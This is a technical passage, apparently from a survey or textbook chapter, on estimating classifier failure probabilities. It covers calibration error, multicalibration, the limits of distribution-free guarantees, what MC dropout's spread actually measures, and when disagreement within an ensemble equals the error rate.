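Whether calibration error is the wrong measure depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a classifier is about to label photos from a new camera, and the evidence suggests that it is equally likely to mislabel none of them or 20% of them. A forecaster can then coherently assign each photo a 0.10 probability of being mislabeled. But the observed failure rate in a large batch will be near 0% or near 20%, so the calibration error will be about 0.10 either way. The forecaster could predict that error in advance, yet an operator who plans for 10 errors in every 100 photos will still be wrong. If the operator checks 20 photos and finds no errors, the probability of the 20% case falls to about 1%, and the forecaster should lower the probability of error for the next photo from 0.10 to about 0.002.

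Gopal's reverse example also looks different to an operator. If the observations come independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, the model has zero calibration error, which Gopal calls misplaced trust in an incorrect model. The model is wrong about how the observations relate to each other, since under the model they would cluster around a common θ, but its probability for each observation on its own is exactly right.

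Gopal proposes replacing the target of zero calibration error with a posterior predictive check. The analyst picks one version of the model at random, uses its probabilities to generate labels for the whole test set, and calculates the averaged model's calibration error on those labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of calibration errors implied by the model's uncertainty. The analyst then compares the calibration error on the real labels with that range.

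Gopal tried this on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 19 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. Under zoom blur, the calibration error grew with severity but stayed within the simulated range for both MC dropout and the ensemble. Some kinds of noise pushed it outside. The check is lenient because a model fails only if the real value lies outside the simulated range, and a very uncertain model has a wide range. Gopal therefore prefers models with narrow ranges among those that pass. Passing means that the model's uncertainty allowed for an error of that size. The scores remain miscalibrated, and Gopal accepts that low calibration error can still be a goal.

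### Calibration on many reference classes

Instead of choosing one reference class, a developer can require the scores to be right on many at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as multicalibration. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, define it in terms of reference classes. Let f(x) be the score for case x, and let y be 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are multicalibrated on a collection of classes, within a tolerance ε, if for every class S in the collection

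| average of f(x) over S − average of y over S | ≤ ε.

The classes can overlap, and they can be defined partly by score, as in "night photos with a score of 0.05". This makes the condition stronger than ordinary calibration, which covers only groups defined by score alone.

To achieve it, the developer looks for a class on which the average score is off by more than ε, shifts the scores in that class by the size of the gap, and repeats. Each shift reduces the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between f(x) and y. Since the Brier score can't fall below zero, the process has to stop.

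The 800 easy photos with a score of 0.05 have a Brier score of 0.0475. The failure rate for the night photos is 0.15 above their score, so the developer raises their scores to 0.20. This lowers the Brier score by the night photos' share of the cases times the square of the gap, 0.125 × 0.15² = 0.0028. The average score over all 800 photos is now too high, at 0.069, and lowering the scores of the other 700 to 0.029 corrects it.

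In 2021, Dwork, Kim and colleagues proposed outcome indistinguishability, which evaluates scores by comparing real failures with simulated ones. The simulation marks each photo as a failure at random, with the stated probability. The scores pass if no test in an agreed set can distinguish the simulated failures from the real ones. The requirement gets stricter as the tests get more access, first to the scores and then to the workings of the model that produced them. When the tests use only the case, its outcome and its score, the requirement is closely equivalent to multicalibration. In either form, scores can pass without being the true individual probabilities.

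Different sets of scores can pass the same tests. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of the days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Someone who knows only the dates and the weather record can't tell the two worlds apart. A fixed classifier with definite answers resembles the second world, even if its failures look random to everyone who uses it.

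Roth and colleagues show that two people who accept the same data can't keep very different scores for many cases. Suppose their scores differ by more than ε on a sizeable share of the cases. They split those cases into the ones where the first person's score is higher and the ones where it is lower, and take the larger group. The two average scores in that group differ by more than ε, so the observed failure rate must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them. The person whose average is further from the observed rate shifts their scores in that group to match it, which improves their Brier score. They repeat this until their scores differ by no more than ε on almost every case.

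For example, if one monitor gives the night photos 0.05 and another gives them 0.20, the 20 errors in 100 photos are evidence against the first monitor's estimate. Roth and Tolbert estimate, leaving out constant factors, that about 34,000 labelled cases are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the inputs are. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on five datasets about people, including criminal records and credit applications. They report that it converged quickly and left the models with almost identical predictions.

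The procedure guarantees that the two models will agree on all but a small share of cases. Because it stops at that point, both may still be far from the real probabilities. Roth and colleagues suggest giving the cases where the models still disagree more attention, for instance from a panel of experts.

Dawid found a similar limit for an infinite series of forecasts. Any two forecasters who use the same information and are calibrated on every class that this information can define must eventually agree. But changing the forecasts for a finite number of cases doesn't affect long-run calibration, so even an infinite record can't determine the probability for any single case.

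### Why data cannot guarantee a probability for each input

A weaker guarantee would provide an interval that reliably contains each photo's own failure probability. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) study guarantees of this kind for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers meant to include the right one. A distribution-free guarantee must hold however the inputs and outcomes are distributed. Earlier work had shown that, for numerical predictions with continuously varying inputs, a distribution-free guarantee for each input forces the sets to be infinitely wide on average.

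The reason is easiest to see for failure probabilities. Suppose a method uses 10,000 labelled photos to calculate an interval for a new photo's failure probability, and the interval must contain that probability at least 95% of the time, for every photo and every distribution. Suppose also that the new photo is so rare that the 10,000 almost certainly don't include it. Consider two cases that are identical except that the classifier always gets this photo right in one and always gets it wrong in the other.

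The labelled data are almost certain to be the same in both worlds, so the method cannot distinguish them. The interval must contain 0 at least 95% of the time in one world and 1 at least 95% of the time in the other, so it must contain both, and everything in between, about 90% of the time or more. The operator learns nothing from an interval that runs from 0 to 1, and collecting more photos doesn't help as long as most new photos are not already in the data.

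Barber and colleagues also consider a compromise, requiring the guarantee to hold within every group that makes up at least a given share of the cases. If groups can be as small as 5% of cases and the prediction sets may miss the right answer 10% of the time in each, a developer can meet the requirement by making sets that miss only 0.5% of the time overall, because even if all the misses fell in one 5% group, its miss rate would be 10%. But these sets may be very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can make them much smaller when the requirement covers every possible group.

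A developer can get useful guarantees by choosing a limited set of groups in advance, such as night photos and photos from each camera. A narrower answer for one photo requires an assumption that connects it to others, such as that similar images fail at similar rates. Someone then has to decide which images count as similar, which is again a choice of reference class.

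## What does the spread of MC dropout measure?

A trained network normally gives the same photo the same label on every run. MC dropout makes the runs differ by switching off random units, so their spread measures how much the label depends on which units are off. If 90 of 100 runs label a photo "cat" and 10 label it "dog", that doesn't mean "cat" has a 10% chance of being wrong. The photo and the learned weights stay the same across runs, and all 100 runs could agree on a wrong label.

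### The procedure and its two outputs

Dropout began as a training method. At each training step, the software switches off each unit with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. MC dropout (the letters stand for Monte Carlo, or random sampling) leaves it on:

1. Train the network with dropout at a chosen rate.
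2. Give the trained network an input, switch off a random set of units and record the output.
3. Repeat step 2 with a new random set each time, for T passes in all.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction, and calculate how much they differ to get the spread.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Extra passes make the estimates of the average and spread more precise but add no information about the input.

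For a classifier, averaging the class probabilities over the dropout passes gives a predictive distribution. One minus the averaged probability of the output label is therefore the probability, under the model, that the label is wrong.

The spread measures how much the predicted probability varies between passes, which is different from the chance of error. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.90 in every pass. The average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is zero. If the probability is 0.80 in half the passes and 1.00 in the other half, the average is still 0.90 but the standard deviation is 0.10. The implied chance of error is 10% in both cases. The spread can also be zero when the chance of error is 50%, as with the earlier ensemble whose members both gave 0.5.

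When a model predicts a number, each pass gives the centre of a bell curve whose width represents noise in the outcome. Averaging the curves gives a predictive distribution, which can be used to calculate the probability that the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. A larger spread in the centres widens this distribution, but the failure probability also depends on the noise.

### Dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference

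Gal and Ghahramani's case for MC dropout rests on Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian treats the network's weights ω as unknown, starts with a prior distribution over them and updates it on the training data. The result is the posterior distribution, p(ω | data). To predict the outcome y for an input x, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible weights:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | data) dω.

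Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to match the posterior as closely as possible. Gal and Ghahramani use dropout's random switches to define q. Under q, the weights that carry a unit's output are all zero with probability r, the dropout rate, and otherwise have their learned values.

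They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Bringing q closer to the posterior then means minimising

−Σ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where the sum runs over the training examples and E_q is the average over the random switches.

The first term penalises a poor fit to the training data. Dropout training already gives an unbiased estimate of it by drawing one random set of switches for each example. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squares of the learned weights, which is the same as weight decay, a penalty engineers commonly add to stop weights from growing too large. An ordinary network with dropout and suitable weight decay therefore minimises the same function as the Bayesian approximation. Averaging its passes estimates the integral with q in place of the posterior.

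The argument shows that training searches for the best q of this form, but even the best one may be far from the posterior. The form is restrictive because the engineer fixes the dropout rate in advance and training adjusts only the weights.

Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the spread isn't calibrated, since its scale can change with the size of the numbers in the data. They suggest comparing a new input's spread with the spreads on the training data, which makes the spread a way to rank inputs. A standard deviation of 5 is extreme if most training inputs have one between 0.2 and 2, but small if most have one between 10 and 15.

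### How the dropout rate sets the spread

Consider a numerical prediction that depends on a single unit, which contributes 10 to the output. Most software divides the output of the units that stay on by 1 − r, so that dropout leaves the average unchanged. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the contribution is 10 / 0.9 = 11.1 in nine passes out of ten and zero in the tenth. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.3. At a rate of 0.5, the contribution is 20 in half the passes and zero in the other half. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is also 10. In general,

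standard deviation = 10 × √(r / (1 − r)).

The estimate and the evidence for it are the same at both dropout rates. But if we read the spread as the standard deviation of a Gaussian error, the chance of being off by more than 5 would be 13% at the lower rate and 62% at the higher one.

Training with dropout also changes the weights, so the contribution might not stay at 10. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) derives the trained result for a linear network of d units that estimates an average. The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(r / ((1 − r)d)), where r is the dropout rate, whatever the weight decay. With 100 units that contribute 10 in total, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 at the lower rate and 1.0 at the higher one, so it still triples. The spread therefore depends on the size of the network as well as the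 dropout rate.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) tested a similar calculation in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*. They trained a linear network of 500 units on 3,200 numbers that averaged about 10, first with a standard deviation of 1 and then with a standard deviation of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the theory predicts a variance of 0.050 across passes for both datasets, and they measured 0.058 for the first and 0.076 for the second. The measured variance rose by less than a third even though the variance of the data was a hundred times larger. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect, increasing the measured variances to 0.214 and 0.249.

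The standard error of the average is 0.018 for the first dataset and 0.18 for the second, while MC dropout's standard deviations at a dropout rate of 0.2 are about 0.24 and 0.28. The spread therefore tracks neither the uncertainty about the average nor the noise in single observations.

Verdoja and Kyrki then trained a larger, non-linear network on noisy data with a constant average. When the last layer had a bias term (a learned constant added to the output), training reduced all the weights to zero and stored the answer in the bias, so the spread disappeared. Without the bias term, the spread was constant at any given dropout rate and grew as the rate increased.

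### The duplicated-data lemma

Osband and colleagues prove a more general result. Take any network, loss function L and weight penalty R, and train with a fixed dropout rate to minimise

average over examples and switches of [L(example, weights, switches) + R(weights)].

Their lemma says that the distribution of outputs under dropout doesn't change if every example in the dataset appears twice, or a thousand times.

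Duplicating every example leaves the average loss unchanged, so the same weights minimise it. The random switches depend only on the dropout rate, which also hasn't changed, so the distribution of outputs stays the same.

More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.05 after 400. But in Osband and colleagues' linear network, any two datasets with the same average produce the same dropout spread, even if one has far more real observations. The problem therefore isn't limited to exact copies of the data, which carry no new information. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", but they also trained a small non-linear network on increasing amounts of data. Its dropout spread did not narrow, whereas the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data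 behaved much more reasonably.

An agent may repeatedly choose between two options by running one dropout pass and taking the option that looks better. Each pass has some chance of switching off all the units that estimate the better option's value. With a fixed dropout rate, this chance never falls to zero as the agent sees more data, so the agent keeps making the same mistake.

### Two replies to the lemma

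The original derivation offers one reply, because it includes a noise term that depends on the size of the dataset. For a numerical prediction, Gal and Ghahramani's total variance is

1/τ + variance across passes, where 1/τ = 2Nλ / ((1 − r)l²).

Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay, and l reflects how quickly the engineer expects the true function to vary.

If λ stays fixed, as the lemma assumes, doubling the dataset doubles the noise term, so the model becomes less certain with more data when it should become more certain. Under the derivation, the assumed noise 1/τ would stay fixed and λ would halve. That changes the weight penalty, so the lemma no longer applies. But in the linear network the ratio of the spread to the mean doesn't depend on weight decay, so the spread still doesn't shrink relative to the prediction.

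The reply shows only that the lemma doesn't cover the full Bayesian procedure. The noise term also represents randomness in the outcome, so it doesn't measure what the model has yet to learn. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani chose τ by checking predictions against held-out data, and for classifiers they set it to 1.

A stronger reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a problem because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data. Their method replaces dropout's on-off switches with a smooth approximation, so training can adjust each layer's rate along with its weights.

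Training now minimises the average loss plus the KL term divided by N. Part of the KL term pulls each dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly in layers with more units. Dividing by N weakens this pull as the dataset grows, which lets the rates fall. Duplicating the data therefore changes the result, and the lemma doesn't apply.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The spread fell too, and the estimated noise approached its true value. On handwritten digits, the rates fell to zero in the first two layers but changed relatively little in later ones. The method also improved calibration on street scenes.

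Concrete dropout thus lets the spread change with the amount of data, but perhaps not at the right speed. In theory the dropout rates should reach zero with unlimited data, but with 10,000 points on a straight line they were still well above zero. Osband and colleagues note that nothing guarantees how fast the method converges or how close it is to exact Bayesian inference.

Engineers still choose dropout rates by hand. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, tried nine rates from 0.2 to 0.6 and warns that too low a rate may understate uncertainty.

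### Peaks that come from the design

Gal and Ghahramani expected MC dropout's predictive distribution to have many peaks, or modes. In a Bayesian posterior, several modes mean that the data support several competing explanations. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) argues that the modes of the dropout posterior are an artefact of the method.

Suppose a model has two weights, which training sets to 3 and 2. If dropout acts on each weight separately, the only possible pairs are (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). At a dropout rate of 0.1, their probabilities are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. These probabilities stay the same even if the data clearly show that both weights are close to their learned values. Training changes the first pair, and dropout produces the other three by replacing one or both of its numbers with zero.

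Le Folgoc and colleagues show this with a regression model that has ten weights, and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions under dropout. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with one peak, but MC dropout puts a separate peak at each of the 1,024 functions. None of them is the true function, so MC dropout gives the true function zero probability. A finite ensemble also gives zero probability to every function outside it, and it may still predict well. The artificial peaks matter more here, because the spread measures the distance between them.

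They suggest that MC dropout is better understood as inference in a different model, where every weight has its own on-off switch. A Bayesian would use the data to learn how likely each switch is to be on, but MC dropout draws the switches from their prior probabilities.

### A gap in the training data

Epistemic uncertainty should usually be higher where a model has seen no data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on a wavy curve with a known formula. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, none of them with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The MC dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

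They compared MC dropout with two Bayesian methods. One was a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on curves and whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The other was a small Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior.

Both Bayesian methods gave narrow uncertainty bands near the training points and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. MC dropout's band had nearly the same width everywhere, at all three dataset sizes. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the band, but its width stayed nearly uniform.

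Djupskås and colleagues also trained the dropout network from four different random seeds, which set its starting weights. The resulting curves differed, with mean squared errors between 0.14 and 0.33, but the spread behaved the same way each time. When they pooled the predictions from different seeds, however, the combined band widened in the gap and beyond the data, much as the Bayesian bands did, because the networks' predictions differed most where no data constrained them. The resemblance was even closer without dropout. The useful variation therefore came from training several networks, as an ensemble does.

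The width of the Bayesian bands in the gap depends on prior assumptions, so the bands are not a record of actual errors. A second, more direct experiment used training data from a two-dimensional surface, with a hole in the data where the surface had ripples that the model never saw. MC dropout's errors were large inside the hole, but its variance was the same there as elsewhere.

These are small artificial problems, and the authors say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. The comparison is also imperfect because the Bayesian network used a different type of unit. Gal and Ghahramani had found a less uniform spread when they trained much larger networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The spread increased beyond the end of the data with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output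 levels off. The tanh networks also ended up with almost the same spread at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so deeper networks can sometimes compensate for a change in the dropout rate, which the linear one can't.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that MC dropout in a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units can't represent higher uncertainty between two groups of data than at the groups themselves. In tests, such networks were often more confident between the groups than at the data. Wide networks with more layers can in principle represent the higher uncertainty, but in tests they still underestimated it, or sometimes showed as much uncertainty at the data as between the groups.

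### Reading the average and the spread

The spread measures how much a prediction varies when units are dropped at random, usually at a rate the engineer chose. It can be compared between inputs to the same network, and it may be higher for failures than for successes. It is not the probability of failure, and the same spread can mean different things in different networks or at different dropout rates.

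The averaged predictive distribution is a better source for a probability of failure than the spread, because the error probability it gives can be checked against labelled cases even if the Bayesian derivation fails. Gal and Ghahramani found that MC dropout had better test log-likelihood than two earlier Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets they tried. This score is higher when a model gives more probability to the actual outcome. The gain from dropout itself could be modest. On Boston house prices, the score was −2.46 with dropout and −2.59 without it, and both predictions included a noise term tuned on held-out data.

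The average of the passes can also be more useful than their spread for choosing which predictions to trust. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found that, on eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, the entropy of MC dropout's averaged prediction worked better for this than mutual information, which measures only disagreement between passes.

But averaging doesn't remove the influence of the dropout rate. Suppose a single unit gives "cat" a log-odds of 2 over "dog", a probability of 0.88. With the same rescaling as before, a dropout rate of 0.1 lowers the averaged probability to 0.86, and a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.74. The implied chance of error rises from 14% to 26% between the two rates, although the unit and the photo are the same. The effect is usually smaller when many units contribute to the prediction, but the probabilities still need to be checked again if the rate changes.

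The averaged prediction can also have low uncertainty when it is wrong. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, the averaged predictions had lower entropy when they were wrong (0.451) than when they were right (0.571). Keeping only the half of the predictions with the least uncertainty reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points on one dataset, because the passes agreed on many of the errors.

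An operator who sees 0.1 from MC dropout needs to know which output it is. If it is one minus the average probability of the chosen label, it estimates the chance that the label is wrong, and the operator can check that estimate against labelled cases. If it is the standard deviation of the label's probability across passes, it means the probability typically varied by about 0.1 around its average as dropout removed different units. The label could still be wrong 1% or 50% of the time.

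## When does disagreement within an ensemble equal the error rate?

Networks trained from different random seeds can give different answers for the same photo. Disagreement within an ensemble of these networks measures how much an answer depends on the training run, whereas the spread of MC dropout measures how much it depends on which units are off. In many experiments, two networks trained from different seeds disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. An operator could use this to estimate an error rate without labels, but the estimate is reliable only under a condition that requires labels to check. The estimate is also for a single network, and the whole ensemble usually makes fewer errors.

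### Averages, votes and spread

The networks in a deep ensemble, the method Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed, differ because each starts from random weights and sees the training examples in a random order. Bagging, an older method, instead gives each network its own random resample of the data. In their experiments, bagging made the results worse, and they point out that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports tests in which five networks clearly improved on one, and using more than ten added little. Each extra member requires training and running another full network.

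Suppose five networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30 for the same photo, with the remaining probability on "dog". The average is 0.72, which implies a 28% chance that "cat" is wrong. Four of the five networks favour "cat", so its vote share is 0.80, which would imply a 20% chance of error if we read it as a probability. The average and the vote share differ because a network that gives "cat" 0.60 counts the same in the vote as one that gives it 0.95. The standard deviation of the five probabilities is 0.24.

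### Is an ensemble a sample from a Bayesian posterior?

If an ensemble's members were samples from a Bayesian posterior, their average prediction would approximate the integral over all possible weights that MC dropout also tries to estimate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one candidate model is true and gradually settles on the best one, while an ensemble combines its members into a model more powerful than any of them. They therefore expect ensembles to do better when no candidate is true.

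*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) compares two ways to interpret the members of an ensemble. One treats them as posterior samples and uses mutual information as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The other treats their predictions as a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions with no weights attached. Under the second interpretation of the five networks above, the chance that "cat" is wrong lies somewhere between 5% and 70%, and there is no reason to prefer 28% to any other value in that range.

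Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensemble members behave like samples from a posterior. Predictions from such samples should vary more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even among images on which the individual networks are equally uncertain. The predictions of their ensemble members did not vary more, so they advise against treating members as true posterior samples.

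*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) defines the members as samples from the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces with different seeds. The share of members that label a photo "cat" then estimates the fraction of all possible training runs that would give it that label. If that fraction is 80% and the photo shows a cat, a newly trained network has a 20% chance of mislabelling it. This probability applies to a single photo because training is random, but it describes the training procedure, and a network's answer is fixed once training ends. If the photo shows a dog, the chance of error is 80%, and the votes don't show which case applies.

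### Two runs disagree about as often as one errs

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers of the same design on separate random parts of a dataset and counted how often the two gave different labels to the same test case. If each classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the disagreement rate could be anything from 0%, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same case. The measured disagreement rate was close to the error rate for neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a kernel method on pictures of clothing, and decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, even when the error rate was high.

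In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that disagreement matched the error rate almost as closely when both networks trained on the same data. This is more surprising, because shared data should make networks agree. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the starting weights differed, the networks were wrong on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. When the training data differed too, they were wrong on 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

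They also tried CIFAR-100 and photos of house numbers, and varied settings such as network width and batch size. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate with shared data, and was 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate with separate data. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between settings. An exception was a set of simple networks trained on the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Their two rates were further apart, but matched again with only 2,000 training images.

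The larger exceptions came from distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches that cover the same seven classes. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on one style and tested them on all four.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Photos | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
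| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Photos | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photos | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photos | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

Disagreement still matches the error rate under some distribution shifts but is far off under others. When two networks trained on photos were tested on cartoons, they disagreed on 21% of the images, but their error rate was 67%. They agreed on the other 79% and could both have been right on at most 32.8%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 46%.

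Starting from ImageNet weights may have encouraged these shared mistakes, because the two networks initially differed only in their last layer. But networks that started from random weights also disagreed too little. They disagreed on 44% of the cartoons, while their error rate was 73%.

### Why calibrated votes make the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate if the vote shares are calibrated. The proof is short when there are two labels, A and B.

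Imagine a very large number of training runs, and take all the photos on which a share q of the runs vote for A. Two runs picked at random disagree if the first votes A and the second B, or the other way round. The probability of this is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Now consider how often a single randomly picked run is wrong. If the votes are calibrated, a fraction q of these photos really are A. On those photos, the run is wrong if it votes B, which has probability 1 − q. The remaining fraction 1 − q are B, and on those the run is wrong with probability q. The overall error rate is

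q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The two rates are equal at every value of q, so they are also equal over the whole dataset.

Suppose that on each of 100 photos, 80% of an ensemble's runs vote "cat" and the rest vote "dog", and that 80 of the photos show cats and 20 show dogs. A random run mislabels, on average, 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which makes 16 + 16 = 32 errors. Two random runs also disagree on 32 photos on average, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate of a randomly chosen run. A majority vote, however, labels every photo "cat" and makes only 20 errors. The disagreement rate overstates the majority vote's error rate by a factor of 2q, where q is the winning label's vote share, so it is almost twice that error rate when the vote is nearly unanimous.

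The 32% is also an average over the group. A random run has a 20% chance of error on each cat and an 80% chance on each dog, so no individual photo has a 32% chance of error. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, many test cases had more disagreement than error and many others had less, and the differences cancelled only on average. This ruled out a simple explanation they had considered, in which every test case is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they guess at random, which would make disagreement equal error on each case.

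With more than two labels, two independently chosen training runs disagree on a photo with probability 1 − Σ qₖ², where qₖ is the vote share of label k. This is the Gini impurity of the votes. For disagreement to equal the error rate, Jiang and colleagues need only class-aggregated calibration, which means that among all photo-label pairs where the label has vote share q, the label is correct in a fraction q.

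If the votes are not quite calibrated, the gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate can't exceed the calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, when only the starting weights differed, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030. However, the theorem concerns the average over many pairs of runs. Jiang and colleagues leave open why the disagreement of a single pair is usually close to that average.

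### Kirsch and Gal's objections

Kirsch and Gal argue that the theorem nearly restates its own assumption. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the vote shares predict, so the equality means that predicted error matches actual error on average. A calibration check with the whole dataset in one bin would test the same thing. Class-aggregated calibration requires a match at every vote share, which implies a match overall. As Jiang and colleagues also note, the argument doesn't need an ensemble. If a single network's probabilities are calibrated in the same way, two labels drawn at random from them disagree as often as one drawn label is wrong.

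Disagreement can also equal the error rate when the ensemble is not calibrated. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, A gets 10% of the votes on half the cases and 20% on the other half, so the average disagreement is 25%. If A is correct in 25% of the first half and none of the second, the average error is also 25%, because the calibration errors in the two halves cancel.

This objection doesn't undermine the experimental finding, since probability theory doesn't guarantee that trained networks' votes are calibrated. But an operator can't use the theorem to decide when to trust disagreement, because miscalibrated votes can look the same as calibrated ones. In Kirsch and Gal's example, a model assigns B a probability of 80% in cases where B is correct only 30% of the time. If that 80% is B's share of the votes, two runs still disagree 32% of the time, but a random run is wrong 62% of the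 time and the majority vote is wrong 70% of the time.

Kirsch and Gal therefore call the method circular. It is meant to estimate the error rate without labels, but checking its assumption on new data requires labels, which the operator could use to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. They concede that needing labelled test data "would defeat the purpose", but suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration on data similar to the training data.

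Experiments by Kirsch and Gal cast doubt on that too. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but includes shrunken ImageNet photos. They first calculated the calibration error on images with low predicted error, then recalculated it as they added images on which the networks disagreed more. The calibration error grew on both datasets and was larger on CINIC-10. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. Calibration was therefore worst on the images where the networks disagreed most, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about.

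In the same experiments, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off even as calibration got worse, and the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal accept that this pattern is real but say that the proposed calibration measures don't account for it.

### Errors that the members share

Disagreement can reveal only the mistakes that members don't share. For two labels, the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) prove a formula for the rate at which two classifiers are wrong together:

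both wrong = average error − disagreement / 2.

With only two labels, two classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The sum of their error rates counts each disagreement once and each case where both are wrong twice. Their average error rate is half this sum, or the rate at which both are wrong plus half the rate at which they disagree.

If two classifiers each err on 10% of cases independently, they are both wrong on 1% and disagree on 18%. If they share all their errors, they never disagree. For their disagreement rate to equal their 10% error rate, they must both be wrong on 5% of cases, which means they share half their errors, far more than chance would produce.

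The rate at which both networks are wrong can't be negative, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. If two networks disagree on 10% of photos, they are wrong on at least 5% on average, and we can know this without labels. Disagreement sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, because the networks could both be wrong on any number of the photos where they agree.

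Whether the members share an error depends largely on where it came from. Nakkiran and Bansal discuss a training set in which a random 20% of the dogs are labeled "cat". A network that fits every training label will also call about 20% of new dogs cats. They suggest that which dogs it gets wrong changes from one training set to another, so about 20% of the networks call any given dog a cat, and a vote among many networks labels almost all dogs correctly. But if every dog of one breed were labeled "cat", all the networks would learn to call that breed cats, and the vote would be unanimous.

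Their example also suggests how votes can be calibrated without deliberate calibration. If the test labels contain the same random noise as the training labels, 20% of the dogs are labeled "cat", and about 20% of the votes on dogs are also for "cat". Each network then behaves roughly like one random draw from the distribution of labels. Nakkiran and Bansal support this with only preliminary experiments, and it fails when the new cases don't resemble the training data.

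### Spread in numerical predictions

For numerical predictions, an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995 relates spread to error exactly. Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions, f̄ their average and y the true value. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_m − y)² − average of (f_m − f̄)².

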